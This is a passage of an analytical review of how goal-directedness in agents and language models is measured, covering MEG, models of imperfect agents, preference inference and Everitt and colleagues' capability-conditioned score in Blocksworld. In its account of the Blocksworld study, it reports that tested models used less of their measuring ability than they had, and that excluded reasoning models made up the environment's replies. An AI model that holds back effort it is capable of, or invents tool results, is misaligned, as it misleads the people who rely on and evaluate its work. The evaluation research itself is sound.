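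### Widening the goal

The second experiment tested optimal policies on easier and easier tasks. MacDermott and colleagues extended the goal from the corner along the top row and down the last column, for a length of *k* squares, and computed an optimal policy for each value of *k*.

| Length of goal region | MEG for the environment's reward | Unknown-utility score |
|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
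| *k* = 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| *k* = 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| *k* = 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

All four policies are optimal, but the score for the easiest task is half that for the hardest. MacDermott and colleagues explain that more policies do well when the goal is larger, so doing well is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation. The lower scores don't mean that the agents tried less hard.

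The unknown-utility score stays high because the agent keeps going to the same part of the goal region. When *k* is 4, maps of where it spends its time show that it goes to the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its behaviour better than the true reward does, since fewer policies do well on it.

The same result may have a less interesting explanation. When *k* is 4, the gap between the two columns is 16.5 nats. MEG for the true reward depends only on expected utility, so this gap measures regularity that the agent didn't need in order to be optimal. The agent had several equally good ways to stay inside the region and used only some of them, perhaps only because of how the program that computed the policy broke ties. If so, the "narrower goal" that the algorithm found is a result of a programming convention.

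MacDermott and colleagues write that MEG for the true reward decreased as the task became easier, but it rose from 16.8 at *k* = 3 to 18.9 at *k* = 4. They don't discuss the rise, and randomness can't explain it, for the same reason as before.

One possible explanation is that enlarging a goal also raises the best attainable result, which can leave fewer ways of attaining it. Suppose our mouse in the corridor makes two moves and gets 1 for each move that ends on a goal square. If the goal squares are two to the left and two to the right, the best total is 1, which the mouse can get by going left twice or right twice. An optimal mouse then scores ln 4 − ln 2 = 0.69 nats. If we add the square one to the right, the best total is 2, and only going right twice achieves it, so the optimal mouse's score doubles to 1.39 nats. Something similar may happen in CliffWorld when a fourth square brings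 the goal region closer to the start. Another possibility is that the runs stopped at different distances from their limits, since all four policies are optimal and their best β is infinite.

In the first row, the unknown-utility score is 34.3, lower than the 37.8 for the true reward. It should be at least as high if the network can represent the true reward, because it is a maximum over a class that includes that reward. The algorithm gives only a lower bound, which here is at least 3.5 nats too low, so the definition isn't at fault. The spread of 2.6, much larger than in the other rows, suggests that some runs got stuck. The bound could be off by as much or more in the rows where we have nothing to compare it with.

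### Later work

No one appears to have published a replication of these experiments or applied MEG to a larger system. Later work in 2025 and 2026, such as *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured other things. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* objects to behavioural measurement partly on practical grounds, citing a measure that is impossible to compute in some cases and gives unintuitive results in others.

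*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* comes closest to the CliffWorld setting. It estimates a language model's policy in each grid world by counting how often the model takes each action, then reports how many moves are optimal, how random the moves are and how far the policy is from the optimal one. As the grids got larger and had more obstacles, the model made fewer optimal moves and its moves became more random. The study doesn't compute MEG, but it has most of the inputs: an estimated policy, a known goal and a small environment in which anyone can run other policies. Computing MEG there would be a modest next step and the measure's first test on an agent that wasn't designed to make particular mistakes.

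## Whether random noise is a good model of imperfect agents

The maximum entropy policy set covers every level of competence but only one kind of incompetence. A policy in the set that is better than chance but not optimal makes its mistakes at random, and it generally makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Real agents can also fail in other ways. For example, a mouse might slip at the same rate however serious the consequences, plan only one step ahead, or be wrong about where the cheese is.

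### The case for noise that depends on cost

One argument for modelling imperfect agents with random noise is that maximum entropy adds no assumptions beyond the level of success. Another is that the model has only one adjustable number, β, so an observer can't explain away a failure by inventing a weakness that fits it.

Researchers have also long used the model to study human choice. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce assumed that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is on offer. This implies that each option has a fixed weight, and that people choose options with probability proportional to their weights. A Boltzmann policy is the special case where the weight is exp(β × utility). In the 1990s the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey applied this idea to game theory as quantal response equilibrium, in which players make better moves more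 often, though not always, and expect the same of others. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) criticize the model in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, but they cite evidence that it fits various sets of human data.

The standard objection to Luce's assumption is that it fails when options are nearly identical. Suppose a commuter takes the car half the time and a red bus half the time, and the bus company then adds an otherwise identical blue bus. Luce's rule predicts that the commuter will now take the car only a third of the time, although nothing about the car has changed. MEG depends on how we list the available actions for the same reason.

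A less familiar problem arises when an agent acts over several steps. Skalse and Abate (2022) point out in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that maximum-entropy policies may take suboptimal actions with high probability. Suppose a mouse chooses between two chambers, each with ten exits. In the left chamber, every exit leads to nothing. In the right chamber, one exit leads to cheese worth 1 and the other nine lead to traps worth −10. When β is ln 3, a mouse following the maximum-entropy policy would pick the correct exit from the right chamber more than 99.9% of the time. But it would enter that chamber only 23% of the time, because the left chamber lets it choose among ten exits at random. It is hard to think of a real animal that would behave this way.

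### Mistakes that ignore the cost

Orseau and colleagues use an ε-greedy model instead, in a version that spreads the mistakes evenly over the actions that aren't optimal.

Suppose a mouse chooses among three tunnels that contain a large piece of cheese worth 3, a smaller piece worth 2, and a trap worth −10, and it picks the large piece 73% of the time. A Boltzmann policy with β = 1 fits this figure and predicts that the mouse will take the smaller piece in nearly all the other trials, entering the trap about once in 600,000 trials. An ε-greedy policy fitted to the same figure predicts the trap 13% of the time. The Boltzmann policy is the better model if the mouse misjudges the size of the cheese, while ε-greedy suits a mouse that isn't paying attention.

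Orseau and colleagues used their model in a test of whether a system is an agent or a "device", which simply reacts to its inputs. In the test, the system moves around a gridworld containing four balloons.

1. For each balloon, work out the best moves for reaching it from every square.
2. Calculate how probable the recorded moves are for an ε-greedy agent, averaging over the four balloons and over all values of ε.
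3. Calculate how probable the same moves are for a device, averaging over rules that choose a move from the previous move and what is in the square ahead.
4. Start from even odds between agent and device, and update them by Bayes' rule.

| Recorded path | Odds |
|---|---|
| Straight to a balloon | about 940 to 1 for an agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | about 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
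| In circles for 25 steps | hundreds of millions to 1 for a device |
| At random for 100 steps | about 12 to 1 for a device |

The clumsy path gives stronger evidence of agency than the perfect one, partly because it is longer and the balloon is harder to reach. This supports the view that a goal-directed system needn't be optimal. The last row, for the random path, is less informative because the test allows only two explanations. The agent model has a logarithmic loss of 144.1 nats on that path and the device model has a loss of 141.6, but a forecast that all four directions are equally likely would have a loss of only 138.6.

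Averaging over ε also charges the agent hypothesis for its flexibility, which MEG doesn't do for β.

Another path shows how much the verdict can depend on the error model. The system heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it, and goes to another. If an agent must keep the same goal throughout, the odds are about a trillion to one in favor of a device. When Orseau and colleagues allow an agent to switch goals occasionally, the odds for the same moves become about 700 trillion to one in favor of an agent. Under the first model, the change of direction could only be a long run of random errors, which is very improbable.

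### Mistakes in planning

An agent can also fail because it stops planning too soon. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann et al., 2020) models agents that search for a plan, carry out what they have found, and then search again. Each search has a random budget, the number of states the agent will examine before it stops. A heuristic estimates how far each state is from the goal, but the search is noisy, so the agent sometimes explores an unpromising state. When the budget runs out, the agent follows its partial plan to a state that looked promising.

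Agents that plan too little make connected mistakes. In one of the test games, an agent must collect keys to open the doors between it and a gem. If it doesn't plan far enough ahead, it may use its only key on the nearest door and then find another locked door behind it. Every step towards the first door was part of the same bad plan, but a model with independent noise at every step has to treat those steps as separate errors.

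In a comment on Shimi's post about focus, Zhi-Xuan explains that separating the heuristic from the budget roughly separates competence from effort. An agent may be good at searching but spend little time on it, or be bad at searching and make up for it by searching longer. MEG combines competence and effort in a single parameter, β.

To test the planning model, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to guess an agent's goal at intervals along ten paths, six of which were inefficient or failed. The planning model's estimates correlated at 0.89 with the average human guess, compared with 0.51 for a Boltzmann model. When an agent turned back for a key it had missed, the Boltzmann model's estimate changed slowly, because that model assigns a fairly high probability to an agent undoing an earlier action at random.

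This evidence shows only which model people's judgements resemble, and people may be wrong about agents. The Boltzmann model also used a default noise parameter of 1, whereas MEG would have fitted the parameter. On a larger set of paths in the same game, the Boltzmann model identified the right goal slightly more often than the planning model three quarters of the way along (80% of cases against 74%), although it was unfairly given the paths in advance. The planning model assigned the right goal more probability, but many of those paths were generated using its own assumptions. On paths made by five human volunteers, the planning model did reasonably well, identifying the right goal in 79% of cases in the key game and 73% in a block-stacking game.

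### Two chess players

The differences are clearest for two agents that get equal results in different ways. Suppose one chess position in ten calls for a fork, a tactic in which one piece attacks two others at once. The first player always misses forks and plays every other position correctly. The second errs at random, equally often in every kind of position. To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat each position as a separate decision between one good move and one bad move.

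Suppose a good move is worth 1 and a bad move −1 in every position. The first player, who misses every fork but otherwise always makes the good move, averages 0.8 if forks arise in 10% of positions. The second player, who errs at random, gets the same average by making the good move 90% of the time. Now suppose forks matter five times as much, so that finding one is worth 5 and missing one is worth −5. The first player's average falls to 0.4. A random player with this average makes the good move only 64% of the time.

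The table shows how much three models improve on a 50–50 forecast, in nats per move. The third model has one accuracy for forks and another for all other positions.

| Model | Misses forks, equal stakes | Errs at random, equal stakes | Misses forks, forks matter more | Errs at random, forks matter more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| ε-greedy | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
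| Separate accuracy for forks | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.04 |

The maximum-entropy model never distinguishes the players, because MEG depends only on expected utility and both players have the same expected utility. The ε-greedy model distinguishes them only when the stakes differ, because it depends on the number of good moves and not their value. The third model distinguishes them whether or not the stakes differ, but only because we already knew to treat forks differently.

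When forks matter more, the players find 78% of forks and 56% of the other good moves under the maximum-entropy model. The first player instead finds none of the forks and all of the other good moves. If forks mattered nine times as much, this player would average exactly 0 and have a MEG of 0, despite finding the best move in nine positions out of ten. It would be strange to conclude that this player isn't trying to win.

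A planner with limited search could explain why the first player misses forks if their benefit came only several moves later, beyond the depth the player usually searches. But such a planner would also miss other tactics of similar depth, and if its search budget varied randomly, it would sometimes find the fork. A player who misses only forks, including easy ones, has a gap in knowledge rather than a small search budget.

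An observer could also calculate MEG separately for the positions with forks. The first player's unsigned score there would be 0.69, the maximum, with a β of minus infinity. This would reveal the regularity but suggest that the player is trying to avoid forks. The second player would score the same on forks as on other positions with equal stakes.

### When the utility function has to be inferred

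A wrong error model does more damage when the observer is also trying to find out what the agent wants. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person's behaviour as the result of two unknowns, a reward function and a "planner" that turns rewards into actions. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. They prove that any reward function is compatible with any policy if we can choose the planner freely. Watching the person in more environments doesn't necessarily help, because a suitable planner can explain that behaviour too.

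Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation fails as well, because some absurd explanations are among the simplest available. One is that the chess player wants nothing and just happens to play this way. Another is that the player values only the moves actually made. A computer program needs very little extra code to construct either explanation from a record of the behaviour. Any sensible explanation also has an opposite of about the same complexity, in which the player wants to lose and is systematically bad at losing.

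They also conjecture, for mostly qualitative reasons, that the explanation we would endorse is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify human biases in detail. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which observation alone can't supply. People judge each other's aims with some success, so they presumably share such assumptions.

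Skalse and Abate ask the narrower question of how far an agent may depart from the observer's model before the observer draws the wrong conclusion. Their 2022 results assume unlimited data. If the observer uses a Boltzmann model and only wants to know which policies are optimal for the agent, the model works for any agent whose most likely action is always a best one. (In their setting, the agent must also take every action at least occasionally.) The random chess player meets this condition, but the one who always misses forks does not, and the observer would conclude that this player prefers positions in which the fork goes unplayed.

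The conditions are much stricter if the observer wants to know how the agent's utility function ranks all policies. The Boltzmann model then tolerates only a wrong β, and the maximum-entropy model tolerates only a wrong value of its own noise parameter. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the maximum-entropy result. The assumption of optimal behaviour tolerates no error.

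These conditions demand exactly the right ranking, but even if an approximate ranking is enough, small errors in the model can do a lot of harm. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows this by measuring the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when the functions rank all policies the same way, to 1. For any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward function, including the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can produce an error close to 1. For example, our mouse behaves almost identically whether it goes towards the cheese 50.1% or 49.9% of the time, but under the model, we would infer that it wants the cheese in the first case and wants to avoid it in the second.

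A slightly wrong discount rate (how much less the agent values later rewards) or a slightly wrong model of the environment can also produce an error of at least 0.5, which Skalse and Abate call very large. These are worst cases over all possible reward functions. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that considering only some reward functions may avoid some of these cases, as long as the true one is still included.

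### What remains when the utility function is known

MEG for a known utility function avoids most of these difficulties because the observer states the goal in advance instead of inferring it, so absurd reward functions can't enter the calculation. The two nearly random mice both score almost exactly 0, as they should, because a small change in a policy changes its expected utility only slightly.

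The observer still needs a correct model of the environment to calculate what each policy achieves. A small error in this model usually causes a small error in the score, because the utility function stays fixed. The exception is when the best actions are nearly tied, as with the two tunnels whose cheese differed by a crumb.

The unsigned score still has Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of opposites. The signed variant resolves it by assuming that an agent performing below chance is avoiding the goal, which they would call a normative assumption. The assumption is reasonable, but it is wrong for an agent that pursues the goal and performs below chance because of systematic errors.

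Knowing the utility function also doesn't solve the problem of systematic error. A low score may mean that the system isn't pursuing the goal, or that it is but fails in a way that the maximum-entropy set doesn't contain. Suppose a mouse ignores what it sees and always goes where the cheese was on the previous trial. The cheese moves at random, so the mouse gets it half the time and has a MEG of 0. But we can predict every move by assuming that the mouse wants the cheese and believes it hasn't moved since the last trial. Dennett's strategy uses beliefs as well as desires, and MEG in effect assumes that the beliefs are correct.

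We could repair this case by calculating the maximum-entropy policies in the environment the mouse believes it is in, which would give the mouse a score of 0.69. The lectern problem returns if the observer chooses the false belief after seeing the behaviour. To prevent this, the observer could state the belief first and test it on new trials, or average over possible beliefs as Orseau and colleagues average over ε. A low MEG score is therefore weak evidence that a system lacks a goal, at least until someone has looked for patterns in its mistakes.

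### Whether language models err at random

Researchers can look for such patterns directly in language models by asking a model the same question many times. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split a model's errors into bias (consistent error) and variance (inconsistency between attempts). They define error-incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if all its error comes from inconsistency.

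This measure separates the two chess players even if we don't know about forks. Suppose the stakes are equal and we show the players each position many times. With squared error, one of the three versions Hägele and colleagues tried, both players have an average error of 0.2. The first player's error is all bias, so their incoherence is 0. The second player's error is 0.02 bias and 0.18 variance, so their incoherence is 0.9.

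Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, on programming tasks, and on questions about AI safety. They generally collected at least 30 attempts per question. For the programming tasks, they recorded which automated tests each attempt passed.

Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so difficulty alone could have caused this. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a longer half and a shorter half. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

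Model size had a mixed effect on incoherence. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were less incoherent on easy questions but somewhat more incoherent on the hardest ones, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment with small models trained to imitate an algorithm that descends step by step to the minimum of a function, increasing model size reduced bias much faster than variance.

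Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as theory predicts, and bias stayed the same. Averaging would likewise help the random chess player but not the one who misses forks.

These results give some support to modelling language models' failures as random, especially on long tasks. The language models tested all date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. On the multiple-choice questions, each attempt's prompt also contained a different random set of worked examples, which may have caused part of the variance. Variance also includes every kind of inconsistency, and the experiments don't test whether mistakes that lose more utility are rarer than those that lose less, which distinguishes the maximum-entropy model from the ε-greedy one.

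Hägele and colleagues interpret bias as the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective and conclude that advanced systems will more often fail in ways that don't correspond to any stable goal. Both claims call for caution. A chess player who always misses forks makes errors that are pure bias, but still has the right objective. High variance also doesn't show that any single attempt was aimless. One of Zhi-Xuan's planners might pursue the same gem every time but follow a different bad plan on each attempt because its search budget varies. The variance between attempts would be high, and only the sequence of moves within each attempt would reveal the plan.

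## The view that a system should be judged against its own abilities

Two mice may each get the cheese 80% of the time for different reasons. One could have a poor sense of smell and be doing all it can, while the other smells the cheese perfectly but goes the other way one time in five. Most people would say that the mouse with the poor sense of smell is trying harder.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, by Tom Everitt, Cristina Gârbacea and colleagues (April 2025), starts from this difference. They object that AI research often equates goal-directedness with task performance, and give MEG, from a paper Everitt co-wrote, as an example. The criticism is fair wherever MEG depends only on expected utility, as it does in Markov decision processes. In their view, performance reflects a system's abilities more than its willingness to use them. They define goal-directedness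 as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal".

### The share of its abilities that a system uses

Their measure, capability-conditioned goal-directedness or GD, compares three levels of performance:

GD = (E[*R*] of the system − E[*R*] of random play) / (E[*R*] of full use − E[*R*] of random play).

*R* is the return, the total reward a system collects on the task, and E[*R*] is the average return. Random play is the uniform policy, which is also MEG's baseline. "Full use" is the highest average return of any policy with the system's level of the relevant capabilities. The numerator is how far the system's average return is above that of random play, and the denominator is how far above it the system could have got with full use of its capabilities.

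The mouse with the poor nose smells the right direction 80% of the time and always follows the smell. Its expected utility is 0.6, and no policy that relies on this nose can do better, so its GD is 0.6/0.6 = 1. The careless mouse also has an expected utility of 0.6, but it could have achieved 1, so its GD is 0.6/1 = 0.6.

A GD of 0 means the system does no better than chance, and a negative GD means it does worse. A mouse with a perfect nose that goes towards the cheese only 20% of the time has a GD of −0.6. There is no fixed lower limit. If two tunnels out of three contain cheese and a mouse that can smell this always picks the empty one, its GD is −2. A GD above 1 means the observer has underestimated the system's abilities. If the observer thinks a mouse's nose is right 80% of the time, but the mouse gets the cheese 90% of the time, its GD is 0.8/0.6 = 1.33.

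For a single system on a single task, GD is expected utility minus its chance level, divided by a fixed amount. This is the form that the first six requirements in *Optimisation Measures* allow. The new element is the divisor, which differs from one system to another.

### Two mice and two models of the same mouse

MacDermott and colleagues model the mouse's move as depending on the position of the cheese. Given the position, both mice go the right way 80% of the time, so both have a MEG of 0.19. But we could equally well model the move as depending on what the mouse smells. The mouse with the poor nose then follows its only optimal policy, going wherever the smell is, and its MEG rises to the maximum of 0.69. The careless mouse's MEG stays at 0.19, because it always smells the cheese's true position.

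The table adds a third mouse, which correctly smells where the cheese is 90% of the time and goes where it smells the cheese 87.5% of the time. It also gets the cheese in 80% of trials.

| Mouse | GD | MEG, if the move depends on the cheese's position | MEG, if the move depends on the smell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nose right 80% of the time, always follows it | 1 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Nose right 90% of the time, follows it 87.5% of the time | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
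| Nose always right, follows it 80% of the time | 0.6 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

When the model includes the smell, MEG ranks the three mice exactly as GD does. Part of the dispute is therefore about where to account for the limits of a system's ability. GD includes them in the ceiling we compare the system with, while MEG can include some of them in the description of what the system observes, as MacDermott and colleagues do in their example of a mouse that can only smell which way the cheese is.

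Keeping the cheese's position in the model and capping MEG's forecasts at 80% success would not raise the score of the mouse with the poor nose. The best forecast for that mouse would still be 80%, so its score would still be 0.19. MEG rises only when the observer can predict the moves better, which requires knowing what the mouse smelled on each trial. GD requires knowing only how good the mouse's nose is on average.

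This makes GD more practical for abilities that don't resemble a sense. A system that makes mistakes in mental arithmetic acts on wrong totals, and an observer would have to look inside the system to treat those totals as observations. It is much easier to give the system some sums and count its errors.

Both measures still require the observer to find out which mouse has a poor nose and which is careless. The record of successes and failures can't show this, but changing the conditions might. If the cheese smells stronger, the mouse with the poor nose should improve and the careless mouse shouldn't. A larger piece that smells no stronger might make the careless mouse concentrate, but it can't make a poor nose more accurate.

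GD has trouble with systems that can do almost nothing. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* considers a stone that supposedly craves cheese, and suggests that taking account of abilities could in theory deal with such cases. But if nothing the stone can do changes its return, using its abilities fully gives the same return as acting at random, and the formula divides zero by zero. MEG gives 0, which seems the better answer. GD is also hard to estimate for systems with slight abilities. Suppose a mouse's nose is right 51% of the time, so that its ceiling is 0.02. Over a hundred trials, luck alone typically moves its average by about 0.1, and so its estimated GD by about 5.

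### Estimating what a language model could do

Everitt and colleagues use simpler tests to estimate the best performance a language model is capable of, because this can't be worked out from the model's design. They use a text version of Blocksworld, a traditional setting for planning problems. The model reads a description of blocks on a table, reasons in words, and gives one action at a time, such as measuring a block or stacking it on another. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm tall. A measurement returns the true height plus random noise, with a standard deviation of 10% of the height. The prompt states that measurements may be noisy and that there is no limit on how many the model can take.

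There are four main tasks, and each breaks down into abilities that the researchers test separately.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Find the two tallest blocks and stack them | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive Effort | Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible | Thinking of divisions, evaluating them, picking the best |
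| Plan and Execute | Work out such a division and build it | The same three, and building a given pair of towers |
| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights | All five |

In Plan and Execute, a random action replaces the model's chosen action 20% of the time, and a Wikipedia passage appears in the messages 20% of the time as a distraction. Plan and Execute includes these disturbances because psychologists regard persistence despite setbacks and distractions as a mark of goal-directed behaviour in people.

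A simulation then combines the separate results. For Information Gathering, it works like this:

1. Take the block heights from one of the model's runs on the main task.
2. For each block, draw at random one of the errors that the model made when estimating heights was its only job, and add it to the true height.
3. Pick the two blocks that now look tallest, and record their true combined height. This is one sample of full use.
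4. Record the combined height of two blocks picked at random. This is one sample of random play.
5. Repeat 10,000 times and take the averages.

Three blocks can be divided into two towers in 3 ways, four blocks in 7 and five in 15, so a model that stops looking early can miss the best division. The simulation for Cognitive Effort samples how many divisions the model thought of in the separate test and picks that many at random. It adds the model's evaluation errors, then chooses the division that looks best, subject to the model's errors in selecting.

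To see what raises the score, suppose three blocks are 7, 8 and 9 cm tall, and a model measured each block ten times when its only task was to find their heights. The table shows its results if it takes fewer measurements in the main task.

| Measurements of each block | Average height of the tower (cm) | GD |
|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 16.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 16.78 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 16.95 | 0.95 |
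| 10 | 17.00 | 1 |

A model that measures each block once, a tenth of the effort it was capable of, still gets a GD of 0.78. This is because GD measures results rather than effort, and in a task like this the first measurement of each block provides most of the improvement in results.

### What the eight models did

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash from Google DeepMind, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic. Each model attempted every task and subtask from 30 random starting points with three, four and five blocks. The researchers also tried "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, but excluded them because they often made up the environment's replies. Nobody seems to have published GD scores for later models, so the figures describe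 systems that are now several generations old.

Most of the models fell short of full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their scores on Information Gathering and the Combined task were too near 1 to tell whether they fell short. *GDM paper*, an online post about the study, puts these two above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%, and calls the test mostly saturated. If so, the test can't show whether newer models are more goal-directed than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The high scores may also hide a large drop in effort, as a score of 0.95 can in the worked example. A task in which the last part of the effort matters as much as the first would fix both problems.

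Gathering information was the main weakness. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when finding the heights was one step in a larger task than when measuring a height was the whole task. Fewer measurements are sometimes enough. In one run with four blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, saw that two looked taller, measured those two three more times, and built the best tower. But most models didn't build the best towers, so efficient measuring can't explain the whole drop. In a run on the Combined task, the same model measured every block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, and went ahead without doing so. This is strong evidence that the model had an ability it didn't use, though it comes from only one transcript.

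The results also show that GD and performance differ. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had very high GD on it because they did about as well as their results on the separate subtasks predicted. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building towers when told which ones to build, but they did no better than the other models when they also had to plan, so their GD was lower.

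The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which Everitt and colleagues take as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly general property of a model. This is weaker support than four independent tasks would give, because three of the tasks share most of their subtasks. One bad estimate of a model's ability to think of divisions would shift its score on all three.

Two further tests, modelled on how psychologists measure motivation in people, give the GD order a little support. In one, a tower of up to 15 blocks falls partway through the task, and the model can rebuild it or give up. The results matched the GD order except for the Gemini models. The other test counts how many measurements a model takes to estimate one height, with each extra measurement worth less than the last. The typical number followed the GD order except for Gemini 1.5 Flash. However, some of the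 weaker models got stuck repeating the same action, so a high count isn't necessarily a sign of persistence.

Long conversations are another possible cause of the shortfall, because language models often perform worse as the text they work with grows. To check this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation, so that the text was at least as long as in the main task. The models generally did better this way than on the main task, with the main exception of Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose performance dropped because of the length in some settings.

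Everitt and colleagues also changed the instructions for Gemini 2.0 Flash on Information Gathering. Telling it to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. Encouragement can't make a model more capable, so the part of the shortfall that responds to it probably isn't a lack of ability. Most of the shortfall remained, though. They say that performance stayed far below what full use of the model's abilities would give, which is surprising because its overall score is so close to 1. The averages may hide a larger gap with five blocks.

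Newer studies suggest that models later than those of early 2025 still gather information poorly, although none of these studies computes GD. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), language model agents had 50 rounds to delegate work to one of two partners, one of which was better. Over 30 runs, the agents usually settled on one partner, often the worse one, within the first few rounds. A standard algorithm for such problems tried both and then mostly chose the better one. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gave agents up to 100 steps to explore an environment with no other task, and still found a significant deficit in their exploration. The second result raises a problem for GD, because a model that explores badly even when exploring is its only task will score low on the separate test of that ability, and the same behaviour in a larger task will then count as full use of the ability.

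### When doing the parts doesn't mean being able to do the whole

Inferring that a system can do a whole task from its ability to do the subtasks assumes that it could do them together if it tried. One reason to doubt this is that errors compound. An agent that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time will get all ten right only 35% of the time, if the errors are independent. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in language model agents, reports that agents which carry out most individual steps correctly often fail the task as a whole, and compounding would predict some of these failures. GD accounts for compounding because the simulation carries the errors from each part through to the final result.

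Multiplying a model's accuracy on each step can't account for cases where it fails to combine two steps that it gets right separately. *AgentCoMa* (2025) is a set of questions that each need one step of common sense and one of arithmetic. Models usually got both steps right in isolation but answered only 51% of the combined questions, an average gap of 29%. People without special training showed almost no gap, while models built to reason at length had as large a gap as other models. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) found that a reasoning model did better on simpler problems, where the gap was 18% for o4-mini and 49% for GPT-4o.

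These models' failure to combine common sense with arithmetic is better explained by inability than by unwillingness, since combining steps is an ability of its own, which testing the steps one at a time doesn't measure. Everitt and colleagues accept that their method works only if the model understands how the parts fit together, since otherwise they would mistake a lack of planning ability for a lack of goal-directedness. They read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right idea. This is better evidence that the models understood the plan than that they could carry it out while keeping track of everything else.

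*On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) tests models on several questions at once, without requiring them to combine the answers. Each prompt contains between 3 and 20 questions that the model answered correctly in all three trials when each was asked alone. Every model's accuracy on a set of hard science questions dropped substantially. Some of the drop may occur because some questions passed the three trials by luck. A model that gets a question right 80% of the time has a 51% chance of passing all three trials, and will still get it right only 80% of the time afterwards. The paper attributes the drop to models misallocating their thinking when they have a lot to do.

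This explanation fits the drop in measurements in Blocksworld well, but it is hard to classify as a lack of goal-directedness or a lack of ability. A model that gives each question too little thought isn't using an ability it has, which is what GD is meant to detect. But dividing attention sensibly among twenty questions is also an ability, and the model may lack it.

### Who decides which abilities count

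The definition of GD refers to the "relevant" capabilities, which the observer has to choose. Suppose we treat the careless mouse's tendency to follow its nose as one of its abilities. It can then do no better than 80%, so its ceiling is 0.6 and its GD rises from 0.6 to 1. We could do the same for any system by describing whatever it fails to do as something it is unable to do, which is the lectern problem with abilities in place of beliefs and desires.

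The choice is harder for a language model because in one sense it never could have acted otherwise. Its weights and prompt fix the probability of everything it writes. Saying that it could have measured a block ten times can only mean that it does so in another situation we consider similar enough, such as when a prompt asks only for the height. GD therefore depends on which other situations the observer accepts as evidence of ability.

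The study involved such choices. In three of the four tasks, not all the models reliably understood that their first idea for dividing the blocks might not be the best until the prompt included a nudge. That nudge is part of the reason they looked for a second idea. Without it, stopping at the first idea might have counted as laziness or as a misunderstanding, and the scores would have been different.

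Everitt and colleagues also point out that a task may be broken down in several ways, and that a system can make full use of its abilities on one breakdown but not on another. Several models got full marks on Cognitive Effort but not on other tasks. A GD of 1 therefore means only that the system showed no unused ability on the breakdown tested.

The simulation assumes that the divisions a model generates are a random sample of all possible divisions. A model that generates the well-balanced ones first would do better than its simulated ceiling, which is one way to score above 1. In Information Gathering, the simulation also assumes that a model making full use of its abilities stacks the chosen blocks without a mistake, so stacking errors would count as a lack of goal-directedness. The researchers excluded runs that a model didn't finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually around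 100. This happened mainly with smaller models, and it removes some of the runs in which ability or persistence failed most.

### Systems that hold back everywhere

The height test doesn't limit how many measurements a model can take, so a model's errors in it depend partly on how many it takes. Suppose a model measures the 7, 8 and 9 cm blocks once each in the main task, and also measures only once in the height test. Its ceiling is then 16.78 cm, which it reaches, so its GD is 1. A model that takes ten measurements in the height test and three in the main task gets a lower GD, 0.95, even though it measures more in both.

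The study uses the number of measurements in the height test as a second measure of goal-directedness, and the errors from the same test as its estimate of ability. This bias doesn't seem to have determined the ranking, because it works against models that take many measurements in the separate test, and those models mostly had the higher GD.

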